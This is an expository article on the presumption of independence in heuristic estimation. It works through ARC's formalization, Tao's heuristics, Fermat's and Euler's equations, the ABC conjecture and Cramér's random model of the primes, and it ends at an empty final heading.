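# Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

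## What it means to presume independence

The presumption of independence is a rule of thumb for estimating quantities that nobody can calculate. A physicist who wants to know how fast a room cools after someone opens the window cannot follow every molecule of air, so she treats the molecules' velocities as unrelated. Number theorists do something similar when they guess how many primes of some special form lie below a given number. In both cases the person splits the problem into parts, combines the parts as though they were unrelated, and keeps that answer until someone finds a link between them. The practice is old and mostly a matter of judgement. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, gave the practice its present name, described it as compelling, often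 successful and "completely informal", and asked whether a computer program could do it by fixed rules.

### Two coins

Let X be 1 if the first of two fair coins lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and let Y be the corresponding value for the second coin. The *expectation* of X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. E[Y] is also ½. The product XY is 1 if both coins land heads and 0 otherwise, so E[XY] is the probability of two heads.

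The probability of two heads depends on how the coins are related. If two people toss them in separate rooms, knowing one result doesn't help you predict the other. This is *independence*: the probability that both events happen equals the product of their separate probabilities, ½ × ½ = ¼. If you glue the coins side by side with both heads facing up, each coin on its own is still fair, but two heads come up half the time, so E[XY] = ½. If you glue one coin upside down, two heads never come up.

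The *covariance* of X and Y is the difference Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. It is 0 for the separate coins, +¼ for the pair that always land the same way and −¼ for the pair that always land opposite ways. Someone who knows only that E[X] and E[Y] are both ½ cannot tell which of these cases they are in. To presume independence is to estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] anyway, which gives ¼ here, and to keep that estimate until there is a reason to change it.

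The estimate E[X]E[Y] for E[XY] is exact whenever X and Y have zero covariance. This is a weaker condition than independence, so the name "presumption of independence" slightly overstates what the estimate requires. For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let Y = X². Y depends entirely on X, yet E[XY] and E[X]E[Y] are both 0. For events, the two conditions are equivalent, and most of the examples that follow concern events.

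### Tao's two heuristics

The mathematician Terence Tao described two versions of the rule in a 2012 blog post about the ABC conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Nothing in number theory is random. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so it is definitely not prime. Tao nevertheless treats statements such as "n is prime" as if they were random events with probabilities, and then applies one of two heuristics, both of which Christiano and colleagues quote. Under the *basic heuristic*, if the events have "no obvious reason to be strongly correlated", we should expect them to behave as if they were independent. Under the *advanced heuristic*, if the events have some obvious correlation but no further correlation is suspected, we should expect them to behave as if they were independent given whatever causes the obvious correlation.

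The choice of rule can change an estimate considerably. Suppose two colleagues take the same train to work. The train runs late on 10% of days, and on those days each of them is late with probability 0.9. On other days each is late with probability 0.1, for reasons such as lost keys. Overall, each is late 18% of the time, so the basic heuristic estimates the probability that both are late on the same day as 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%. Someone who knows about the train multiplies separately for the two kinds of day and then averages, which gives 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9%. This estimate still presumes that the other causes of lateness, such as lost keys, are independent.

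### Chance and defeasibility

Suppose we want to estimate how many whole numbers x up to N have x and x + 1 both prime. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we ignore any relation between x and x + 1, the basic heuristic gives a probability of 1/ln²N that both are prime, and so about N/ln²N such pairs. This estimate grows without limit as N grows. If we also presume that different pairs are independent, the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard theorem of probability, implies that there are infinitely many pairs with probability 1.

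The true number of pairs is one, namely (2, 3), because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two ways in which such an estimate can be off. *Chance* is the ordinary scatter around an average. Near 10,000 the heuristic gives each x about 1 chance in 85 of starting a pair, so the hundred numbers from there to 10,100 should contain slightly more than one pair on average. Finding none would not be surprising, since the same heuristic puts the probability of that at about 31%. *Defeasibility* is the possibility that a later argument overturns the estimate altogether, as the remark about even numbers does. The probabilities in the estimate account only for chance. The heuristic gave "infinitely many pairs" probability 1 before the remark overturned it, so that probability must have been conditional on our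 having overlooked nothing that links these events.

Evenness is also only one of many links between neighbouring numbers. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, describe a similar failure for triples. If every number n counts as prime independently with probability 1/ln n, there should be infinitely many n for which n, n + 1 and n + 2 are all prime, but there are none. They trace the failure to a bias at every prime p. No prime except p itself is a multiple of p, whereas a random set spreads evenly over all the remainders on division by p. Correcting for evenness therefore still leaves the biases at 3, 5, 7 and all larger primes. The advanced heuristic allows for this, but it gives no rule for when to stop.

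### Zeros from a hash function

The presumption of independence is often more reasonable than the primes make it look. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, a long fixed sequence of simple operations that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros has a definite answer, but no computer could find it by trying all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) inputs.

Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability that at least one input produces all zeros by presuming independence three times. They start with input bits that are each 0 or 1 with probability ½. First, they presume that the inputs to every operation inside the function are independent, so essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random, and so is each output bit. Second, they presume that the 256 output bits are independent of one another, so a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Third,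 they presume that the outputs for different inputs are independent, so the probability that none of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs produces all zeros is (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶) raised to the power 2²⁵⁶. For large n, (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is very close to 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The probability that at least one input produces all zeros is therefore about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

The other 37% is chance. Defeasibility could come in with a different function, one that never sends two 256-bit inputs to the same output. For a random input, its output bits would be uniform and independent, so the second step would hold exactly. But the 2²⁵⁶ inputs would have 2²⁵⁶ different outputs, which is every possible string, so some input must give all zeros. The right probability would therefore be 1, and only the third presumption would be wrong.

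Nobody knows of any such property in SHA-256. Small revisions are easy to find. Running one input and seeing that the output is not all zeros lowers the probability by something on the order of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues think that an argument for moving it by as much as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and hash functions. That is a good reason to take the 63% seriously, although it comes from the state of cryptanalysis and not from the calculation.

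### Neither a proof nor an experiment

Every step in these arguments except the presumption itself is ordinary valid deduction. This is why *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022), a short summary for readers in AI safety, describes them as similar to proofs except that counterarguments can overturn them. A proof has to exclude every correlation, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a heuristic estimate accounts only for the correlations noticed so far. This makes the estimate far easier to produce, but a newly noticed correlation could overturn it at any time.

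The contrast with experiment is less obvious, since heuristic estimates and experiments both give uncertain answers. The relevant kind of experiment is Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average by evaluating randomly drawn cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later and more personal account of the Alignment Research Center's thinking, gives an example. Each number up to 2³⁰ is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average score.

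Suppose, with invented figures, that someone scores 1,000 random numbers out of 2³⁰ (about a billion) and finds 600 at +1 and 400 at −1. Someone who estimates the average score by sampling assumes that the other numbers resemble these, and answers 0.2. Someone who presumes independence starts from an average of 0, because +1 and −1 seem equally likely, and assumes that one number's score gives no information about another's. The known scores therefore replace only 1,000 of the zeros in the sum, and the estimate becomes 200/2³⁰, roughly 0.0000002.

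If the figures came out that way, the sampler would almost certainly be closer to the truth. Christiano and colleagues concede that a thousand random tests of a program that all give the same output are much more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because sampling cannot overlook a key consideration. They want a heuristic argument to explain the result. Sampling would work just as well on a program whose code someone had deliberately made unreadable, so it cannot depend on understanding the program.

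Consecutive primes illustrate the difference. Up to 1,000, the basic heuristic gives about 21 pairs (x, x + 1), but a search finds only one. Chance would produce so large a shortfall about twice in a hundred million tries, so the search shows that the primality of x and x + 1 is linked. It doesn't explain the link, which is that one of the two numbers is always even. Sampling is also impractical for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while a deductive estimate can sometimes do it in a few lines.

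### Why guess zero?

Christiano and colleagues argue that if we are committed to making a best guess about the probability that two events both occur, the product of their individual probabilities is almost inevitable, because we have "no reason to guess either a positive or negative correlation".

The product is the only estimate for the probability of both events under which learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If two events have probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0, if they never happen together, to 0.22, if the second happens only when the first does. The product is 0.0638. Choosing the midpoint, 0.11, would imply that learning the first event had happened raises the probability of the second from 22% to 38%, and a person who knows of no connection between the events has no grounds for that claim.

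The figures 0.29 and 0.22 come from *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for risk analysts that gives nearly the opposite advice. It warns against a "default or reflexive assumption of independence", and the first myth it lists is that all variables are mutually independent. On this view, failing to notice a correlation is no evidence that none exists. A fire, a flood or a bad production batch can disable several components at once, and in engineering such common causes often matter more than random breakdowns. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps and each fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 1 in a million. If every failure comes from floods that reach both pumps, it is 1 in 1,000. When analysts don't know how events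 depend on each other, the report recommends calculating bounds on the answer.

Defenders of the presumption can reply that the estimate is only a starting point. This concedes most of the objection. Presuming that events are independent does not show that they are, and an engineer who approves a plant because of a one-in-a-million estimate has misused the rule. But bounds and a best guess serve different purposes. For the SHA-256 question, the only bounds anyone can currently prove are 0 and 1, which don't help someone who has to bet. The Alignment Research Center accepts that heuristic arguments can fail, but claims that when one does, there is a more sophisticated argument that explains the failure.

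This is what happened with consecutive primes. That it always happens is a conjecture, which seems much safer for arithmetic than for pumps. Any link between x and x + 1 follows from the definition of a prime, so in principle someone can find it by reasoning. But the pumps' shared location in a flood-prone basement is a fact about the building, and no one can deduce it from the two failure rates.

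A more cautious person might reserve some probability for undiscovered structure, and so never assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs. Christiano and colleagues think that a reasonable estimator could be open to such arguments, but they worry that it might avoid certainty only by forever allowing for a counterargument that does not exist.

### The formal problem

Tao's rules rely on a person to decide which correlations are "obvious" and when to stop looking for more. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (submitted 12 November 2022), Christiano and colleagues keep the rules but ask for an efficient program that could replace the person's judgment. The program, which they call a heuristic estimator, takes an expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). Given only the prime number theorem, it might estimate the number of consecutive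 prime pairs up to N at about N/ln²N. If it is also given the argument that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, it should lower the estimate to almost zero. A bad argument should not be able to change the estimate as drastically.

Presuming independence is hard when we have partial knowledge of how events are related. If we know nothing about how two events are related, we can just multiply their probabilities. But suppose we know how each pair among three variables interacts and want to estimate the probability that all three equal 1. The presumption alone does not determine an estimate, and Christiano and colleagues consider finding a coherent way to handle such cases the largest obstacle between formal proof and formal heuristic argument. Their interest in the problem came from AI. In a web announcement that shares the paper's title, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*,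 the Alignment Research Center described the problem as central to its approach to "eliciting latent knowledge", its term for getting a model to report what it knows.

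## Revising an estimate: Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1995. The equation is a good test of the presumption of independence because the right answers are known and the first estimate leaves out several dependencies that we can add one at a time. An appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* revises the estimate in this way.

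### Multiplying two densities

Suppose n = 4 and a, the larger of the two numbers on the left, is 6. Since 6⁴ = 1,296 and b is between 1 and 6, the sum 6⁴ + b⁴ is one of the 1,296 whole numbers from 1,297 to 2,592. Six of these numbers have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, one for each b, and one of the 1,296 is a fourth power, 7⁴ = 2,401. If we presume that the two properties are independent, a random number in the range has both with probability 6/1,296 × 1/1,296. Multiplying by the 1,296 numbers in the range gives an expected 1/216 solutions, or about 0.005.

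The true proportion cannot be 1 in 279,936, because the range has only 1,296 numbers. It must be either 0 or at least 1 in 1,296. The estimate is an average over the positions the powers could have, since we don't know where they fall.

The same steps work for any a and n. The range from aⁿ to 2aⁿ holds aⁿ whole numbers, of which a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ. The nth powers among them are (a + 1)ⁿ, (a + 2)ⁿ and so on, up to the last one whose base is no more than ⁿ√2 × a. There are about ra of these, where r = ⁿ√2 − 1, and the expected number of solutions for that a is therefore

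a × ra / aⁿ = r / aⁿ⁻².

The constant r is 0.41 for squares, 0.26 for cubes and 0.19 for fourth powers. For small a we have to round ra down to a whole number. When n = 4, there is no fourth power between a⁴ and 2a⁴ for a less than 6, so a = 6 is the first case that matters.

We add these numbers over every a to get an estimate for the whole equation. For n = 2, each a contributes about 0.41, so the total is infinite. For n = 3, the contributions are proportional to the terms of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which also grows without limit, but very slowly. The estimate is about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. For n = 4, the contributions are proportional to the terms of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which has a finite total, and for larger n the terms shrink even faster.

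If we also presume that what happens at one a is independent of what happens at another, these totals become probabilities that at least one solution exists:

| Exponent | Estimated probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| n = 2 | 100% |
| n = 3 | 100% |
| n = 4 | 2.8% |
| n = 5 | 0.14% |
| all n from 6 up, together | 0.005% |

### Four corrections for fourth powers

The simplest way to improve the 2.8% estimate is to check a case. For a = 6 the only candidate is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296. So no b works, and the estimate falls to 2.3%. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is technically a failure of the presumption of independence, since the two properties never occur together at a = 6. But there need not be a deeper reason for it, because the estimated probability of this outcome was already 99.5%. Checking more cases lowers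 the estimate quickly. Once we have ruled out every a up to A, the remaining terms add up to about 0.19/A, so a search up to roughly 1,900 leaves a probability of about 0.01%.

The second correction accounts for solutions that are multiples of smaller ones. If a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ and a and b share a factor, we can divide all three numbers by it and get a smaller solution. So if we go through the values of a in order and have found nothing so far, we only need to consider b that share no factor with a. Two random whole numbers have no common factor with probability 6/π², about 0.61, and multiplying by this lowers the estimate from 2.3% to 1.4%. This step also presumes independence, because 0.61 is an average over all values of a, while the sum gives most of its weight to small ones.

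The next revision accounts for the uneven spacing of powers. Half the possible values of b are at most a/2, and for those b⁴ is at most a⁴/16, so half of the sums a⁴ + b⁴ fall in the lowest sixteenth of the range. Fourth powers are also closest together at the low end. Because both sets are densest there, they coincide more often than evenly spread sets would. Replacing the single product of densities with an integral over the range raises the estimate by about 18%, from 1.4% to 1.7%.

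The last correction comes from remainders on division by 5. Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. In one in six of the pairs with no common factor, a is a multiple of 5. Then b is not, so a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 1. The number c⁴ must also leave remainder 1, so the two always have the same one of the four non-zero remainders, which makes a coincidence four times as likely as before. For the other five pairs in six, a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 2 unless b is a multiple of 5, and no fourth power leaves remainder 2. This makes a coincidence 4/5 as likely as before. The average is 1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 4/3, which raises the estimate from 1.7% to 2.2%. This is a smaller effect than in the case of consecutive primes, where remainders settled the question completely. Other divisors give similar adjustments, some up and some down.

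After these revisions the estimate is 2.2%, close to where it started. One reason to trust its rough size is that presuming independence between different values of a can do very little harm here. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are related. So if the estimate for each a is about right, the total cannot be much above 2.8%. Only an unnoticed link between sums of two fourth powers and fourth powers themselves could push it higher. This bound gives no similar support to an estimate of 100%.

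### Why cubes fail

For n = 3, the heuristic falsely gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. A search up to a million finds no solutions, which is suspicious but not decisive, because a heuristic that gives about three solutions in that range also gives a probability of about 5% to finding none. Correcting for multiples doesn't fix the estimate, because it only multiplies every term of the harmonic series by about 0.61, and the sum still grows without limit.

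What overturns the estimate is an identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

So any solution produces a second, much larger one, which produces a third, and so on. Fermat's cubic has no solution to try this on, but the closely related equation x³ + y³ = 9z³ has the solution 1³ + 2³ = 9 × 1³. Putting a = 1 and b = 2 into the same formula gives 919³ + (−271)³ = 9 × 438³, and repeating the process gives infinitely many solutions.

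The identity alone only gives another link between different values of a. With much more careful analysis, mathematicians proved the decisive converse, that every large solution of Fermat's cubic comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there is no small solution, there are none at all, and a short check finds no small solution. The estimated probability of a solution therefore falls from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues note that this argument was found centuries before the general theorem was proved, though it was still far from easy.

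Erdős and Ulam (1971), in *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*, studied random sets that contain each whole number independently, with a probability chosen so that the set thins out at the same rate as the powers 1, 2^α, 3^α and so on. If α is more than 3, then with probability 1 two members of the set add up to a third only finitely often. If α is 3 or less, then with probability 1 this happens infinitely often, and when α is exactly 3 the number of cases up to x grows like the logarithm of x. This makes the Fermat heuristic rigorous, but only for random sets. Erdős and Ulam remark that the actual cubes belong to the exceptional collection of sets, which has probability 0.

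The reason lies in elliptic curves, on which a fixed rule combines any two points into a third. Fermat's cubic is one of these curves. The basic heuristic gives a typical equation of this cubic kind a number of solutions that grows logarithmically. Tao points out in his 2012 post, the source of the basic and advanced heuristics, that some of these equations, such as x³ + y³ = 9z³, have most of the solutions, while others have only finitely many. The estimate therefore describes a mixture of the two kinds and is wrong for Fermat's equation.

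The failure also bears on how to read very small probabilities. *Feynman Fermat and Picard* (Cook, 2011) reports that the physicist Richard Feynman once gave an unpublished probabilistic argument that the chance of Fermat's last theorem being false was "certainly less than 10^-200". Cook calls the argument creative, sketchy and "ultimately nonsensical". That may be too harsh on the method, which suggests the right conclusion for every n above 3. But 10⁻²⁰⁰ covers only chance, and the probability that Feynman had overlooked some structure like the one behind the cubes was much higher.

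### Euler's conjecture

In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler extended Fermat's claim by conjecturing that it takes at least k kth powers to add up to another kth power. For k = 3, this is the cubic case of Fermat's claim. For k = 4, it means that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers.

Here the heuristic's prediction contradicts Euler's conjecture. Erdős and Ulam extended their theorem to sums of several terms, and each additional term raises the threshold by 1, from α = 3 for two terms to α = 4 for three. Three fourth powers are therefore exactly on the borderline, as two cubes are, and in both cases the heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Every other case of Euler's conjecture is also on the borderline. Erdős and Ulam knew of a counterexample for k = 5 (27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which Lander and Parkin had found by computer),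 but they wrote that, as far as they knew, there might be only finitely many counterexamples for each k.

For fourth powers, the evidence at the time favoured Euler's conjecture. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopaedia, records searches that found no solutions for d up to 10,000 in 1948 and up to 220,000 in 1967. These results were still consistent with the heuristic. Repeating the density calculation with three fourth powers gives about 0.1/d expected solutions for each d, or only about one over the whole 1967 search.

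Elkies settled the question in a paper of October 1988. His example was

2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴,

and he proved that there are infinitely many others. Roger Frye then used about 100 hours of supercomputer time to find the smallest:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The heuristic was right that solutions exist and are rare, but it underestimated how many there are. It gives about two solutions with d up to 2 billion, while the entry *Numbers k such that k^4 is a primitive sum of 3 positive fourth powers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists 19, not counting multiples of smaller ones.

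The extra solutions are less surprising given how Elkies found his. *Elliptic curves and integral solutions to A^4+B^4+C^4=D^4* explains that he reduced the problem to finding points on elliptic curves, where one suitable solution leads to infinitely many more. The same kind of structure rules out solutions for cubes. Logan, McKinnon and van Luijk also credit Elkies with a stronger result: for any three positive real numbers whose fourth powers add up to 1, there are solutions whose ratios a/d, b/d and c/d are arbitrarily close to those numbers.

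### The ABC conjecture

Tao wrote his post to explain why mathematicians expect the ABC conjecture to be true. The conjecture concerns the *radical* of a number, which is the product of its different prime factors. For example, the radical of 72 = 2³ × 3² is 2 × 3 = 6. For most sums a + b = c, the radical of abc is far larger than c. It is 1,870 for 5 + 17 = 22, but there are exceptions such as 1 + 8 = 9, where it is only 6. The conjecture is that if a, b and c have no common factor, then for any exponent s greater than 1, c exceeds the radical of abc raised to the power s only finitely often.

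The heuristic argument counts the triples (a, b, c) that could be serious exceptions. In such a triple, a, b and c are all of size about N, and their radicals are at most N^α, N^β and N^γ, where α + β + γ is less than 1. There are at most N^(α+β+γ) ways to choose the three radicals. Few numbers share the same radical (only 24 numbers up to 1,000 have radical 6), and Tao proves that the factor this adds to the count grows more slowly than any power of N. So there are roughly N^(α+β+γ) candidate triples. If we presume that a + b has no special relation to c, the two are equal with probability about 1/N. The expected number of exceptions of size N is then about N^(α+β+γ−1), or N^(−0.1) if the exponents add up to 0.9. Summing over N = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on gives a finite total, so there should be only finitely many exceptions.

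If a, b and c satisfy Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, the radical of aⁿbⁿcⁿ is at most abc, which is less than c³. For n ≥ 4, cⁿ is much larger than c³, so every solution would be a serious exception to the ABC conjecture. A solution with n = 3 need not be one.

Tao saw no structure in the general equation a + b = c like that of Fermat's cubic, though he added that a much less obvious correlation might still exist. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, but Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix believe they have found a gap in it, and Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most specialists regard the conjecture as open.

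The numbers a, b and c must have no common factor. Otherwise 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹, whose radical is always 2, would be an exception for every large k. The same requirement is needed when Fermat's equation is extended to different exponents. The density calculation gives only finitely many solutions to aᵘ + bᵛ = cʷ when the exponents are all 4 or more, but 17⁴ + 34⁴ = 17⁵, and there is a similar equation for every larger exponent.

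For these exceptions, as for the cubes, an algebraic rule makes new solutions out of old ones, either by multiplying through by a common factor or by combining points on an elliptic curve. Solutions then come in families, so treating each one as a separate coincidence gives the wrong count. You can't tell from the rule alone which way to correct the estimate, because the rule needs a first solution to work on. Fermat's cubic has none, but Elkies found one for Euler's fourth powers and used the rule to get infinitely many.

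## Random models of the primes

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér applied the presumption of independence to all the primes at once by replacing them with a random set. The set includes each whole number n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Near a million, for example, each number is included with probability about 1 in 14. If a statement holds for such a set with probability 1, this suggests that it holds for the primes too.

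*Sums of multiplicative functions*, Granville's lecture notes on the distribution of primes, traces the density 1/ln n to Gauss, who worked it out from tables of primes at age 15 or 16. Cramér claimed only that mathematicians might later prove, by other means, some of what his model suggests about the primes. The model has been very useful for guessing what is true. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that the model supports about 30% of the conjectures.

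One of the conjectures it supports is the Riemann Hypothesis. With probability 1, the number of members of the random set up to x differs from the expected number by little more than √x, and the same statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The evidence so far is good, since up to 10²³ Gauss's density overcounts the primes by about 7 billion, while √x is about 316 billion.

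### The longest gaps

The model also predicts how far apart neighbouring primes can be. The k numbers after n are all missing from the random set with probability (1 − 1/ln n)ᵏ, which is about e^(−k/ln n). If k = c ln²n, this equals n^(−c). When c is more than 1, the sum of n^(−c) over all n is finite, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma there are only finitely many gaps this long, with probability 1. When c is less than 1, the sum is infinite, even if we keep only starting points far enough apart that the runs don't overlap, so there are infinitely many such gaps. The longest gap up to x should therefore be about ln²x.

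According to Banks and colleagues, the largest known prime gap relative to this prediction is the gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371. The predicted value there is about 1,230, so the ratio is 0.92. The best proved upper bound is far weaker. It grows like x^0.525, which is about 100 million at the same point if we ignore a constant factor.

### Correcting for small primes

The model gives about N/ln²N twin primes (pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime) up to N. This presumes that x and x + 2 avoid each possible divisor independently, which we can check one divisor at a time.

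For a random x, the numbers x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, because they have the same parity. Independence would give a quarter, so we double the estimate. For neither to be a multiple of 3, x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, because if it leaves remainder 1 then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. This happens a third of the time, while independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so we also multiply the estimate by 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4.

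| Divisor | Both avoid it, if independent | Both avoid it, in fact | Correction | All corrections so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 | 1.367 |

For every prime p above 2, the correction is 1 − 1/(p − 1)². These factors approach 1 so fast that their product converges. Together with the factor of 2 from p = 2, they give 2C₂ ≈ 1.3203, where C₂ is the twin prime constant. The corrected estimate is 1.32 N/ln²N.

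Primes are more common among small numbers, so when comparing the estimates with a true count, it is better to add up the probabilities number by number than to use the density at N for the whole range. Up to 10,000, the uncorrected model then gives about 160 twin prime pairs and the corrected one about 210, compared with a true count of 205. The count in the uncorrected model has a standard deviation of about 13, so its estimate is off by more than three standard deviations.

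G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured the corrected formula in 1923, along with a version for any pattern of k numbers. The correction for p is (1 − ν(p)/p) ÷ (1 − 1/p)ᵏ, where ν(p) is the number of different remainders the pattern leaves on division by p. The formula gives 0 if the pattern leaves every possible remainder for some p, as x and x + 1 do for 2, and as x, x + 2 and x + 4 do for 3. The only primes that fit the second pattern are 3, 5 and 7. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, notes that Hardy and Littlewood reached the formula by a completely different route, which is a good reason to believe it. Nobody has proved it even for twin primes, although Ben Green and Terence Tao proved that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of every length.

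Cramér's model can be wrong about nearly every pattern of primes and still predict typical gaps well. Soundararajan (2006), in *The distribution of prime numbers*, explains this with a result that Patrick Gallagher published in 1976. Pairs of primes 6 apart should be twice as common as twins, and pairs an odd distance apart hardly exist, but the Hardy–Littlewood corrections average to 1 over all patterns of a given size. So if the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds in a suitably uniform form, Cramér's model is right that a proportion e^(−λ) of gaps are at least λ times the average, or about 14% for λ = 2. Like the conjecture, this prediction remains unproved (*The Poisson Tail Conjecture for primes in short intervals*, 2026).

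### A constant that depends on where you stop

Cramér's model assumes the density 1/ln n, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* derives it by presuming independence. A number x is prime exactly when no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides a random number with probability 1/p. If these events are independent, x is prime with probability D(x), the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. Going from x to x + 1 adds a factor of (1 − 1/x) to this product if x is prime, which happens with probability D(x). On average, D falls by D(x)²/x at each step, so 1/D rises by about 1/x. Summing these increases gives 1/D(x) ≈ ln x, so D(x) ≈ 1/ln x.

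That is the right answer, but the calculation does not use the actual primes. If we do use them, we can apply Franz Mertens's theorem that the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes up to z is about e^(−γ)/ln z, or 0.56/ln z, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The product over all primes below x is then about 0.56/ln x. But we only need to check primes up to √x, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the product over those primes is about 1.12/ln x. Near a million, the two products are about 4.1% and 8.1%, while the true density is 7.2%. Both calculations start from a correct test for primality and presume independence in the same way.

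The longer product is wrong because if no prime up to √x divides x, then no larger prime below x does either. Including factors for the larger primes, as if they were independent conditions, halves the estimate.

The failure of independence for primes below √x is harder to see. Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 repeats every 30 numbers, and within each block of 30 the three events are exactly independent. For the primes up to 19, the block is 9,699,690 numbers long, and for the primes up to √x it is far longer than x. The numbers up to x are therefore only the start of a block, and the start is not typical of the whole. For example, no positive number up to a million is a multiple of 101, 103 and 107, because their product is 1,113,121, but independence would give each number about one chance in 1.1 million of being a multiple of all three. Many such combinations together account for the 12% error.

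George Pólya suggested stopping at x^0.56, where the product is about 1/ln x. But the only reason to choose that exponent is that we already know the answer. Hardy and Littlewood had noticed that the result depends on the stopping point. They thought this was enough to show "the unsatisfactory character of the argument", and added that probability is "not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics".

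The twin prime correction doesn't have this problem. At p = 101 its factor differs from 1 by only 1 in 10,000, so it hardly matters whether we stop the product at √x or at x. Large primes, where independence is doubtful, barely affect the ratio of the two probabilities, although they do affect each probability.

### Maier's theorem

For about fifty years, according to Pintz, mathematicians generally believed that Cramér's model was reliable for questions that did not involve particular small divisors. Counting the primes in a short interval seemed safe. For any fixed A above 2, the model predicts that the interval from x to x + lnᴬx contains close to ln^(A−1)x primes once x is large. In 1943 Atle Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann Hypothesis, that this prediction is correct for almost all x. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that it is not correct for all x, because there are arbitrarily large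 x for which the interval has too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others for which it has too few.

Granville explains how to find them. Let P be the product of all primes up to z, and let x be a multiple of P. Then x + j has a prime factor up to z exactly when j does, so the numbers just after x have the same pattern of small prime factors as the numbers just after 0.

By Mertens' theorem, a proportion of about 0.56/ln z of all numbers have no prime factor up to z. Up to z², the only such numbers are 1 and the primes between z and z², which make up a proportion of about 1/ln z², or 0.5/ln z. This is 11% below the average, the same discrepancy as before, since 0.56/0.5 = 1.12. Up to z^2.76, the proportion is about 1% above the average. As the interval gets longer, the proportion continues to oscillate around the average by smaller and smaller amounts. An interval with more numbers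 that have no small factor should contain more primes.

To prove that it does, Maier used many of these intervals at once, starting at successive multiples of P, and arranged them as the rows of a table. If j shares a factor with P, column j contains no primes. Each remaining column is a sequence of numbers P apart, and for suitable P the primes are spread evenly among these columns. Adding up the primes in the columns gives the total, and so the average for a row. If the average is 1% too high, at least one row is at least 1% too high. Pintz shows that with a slightly different choice of P, the argument works with tools available in the 1930s, so the proof could have been found when Cramér published his model.

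### Errors too small for chance

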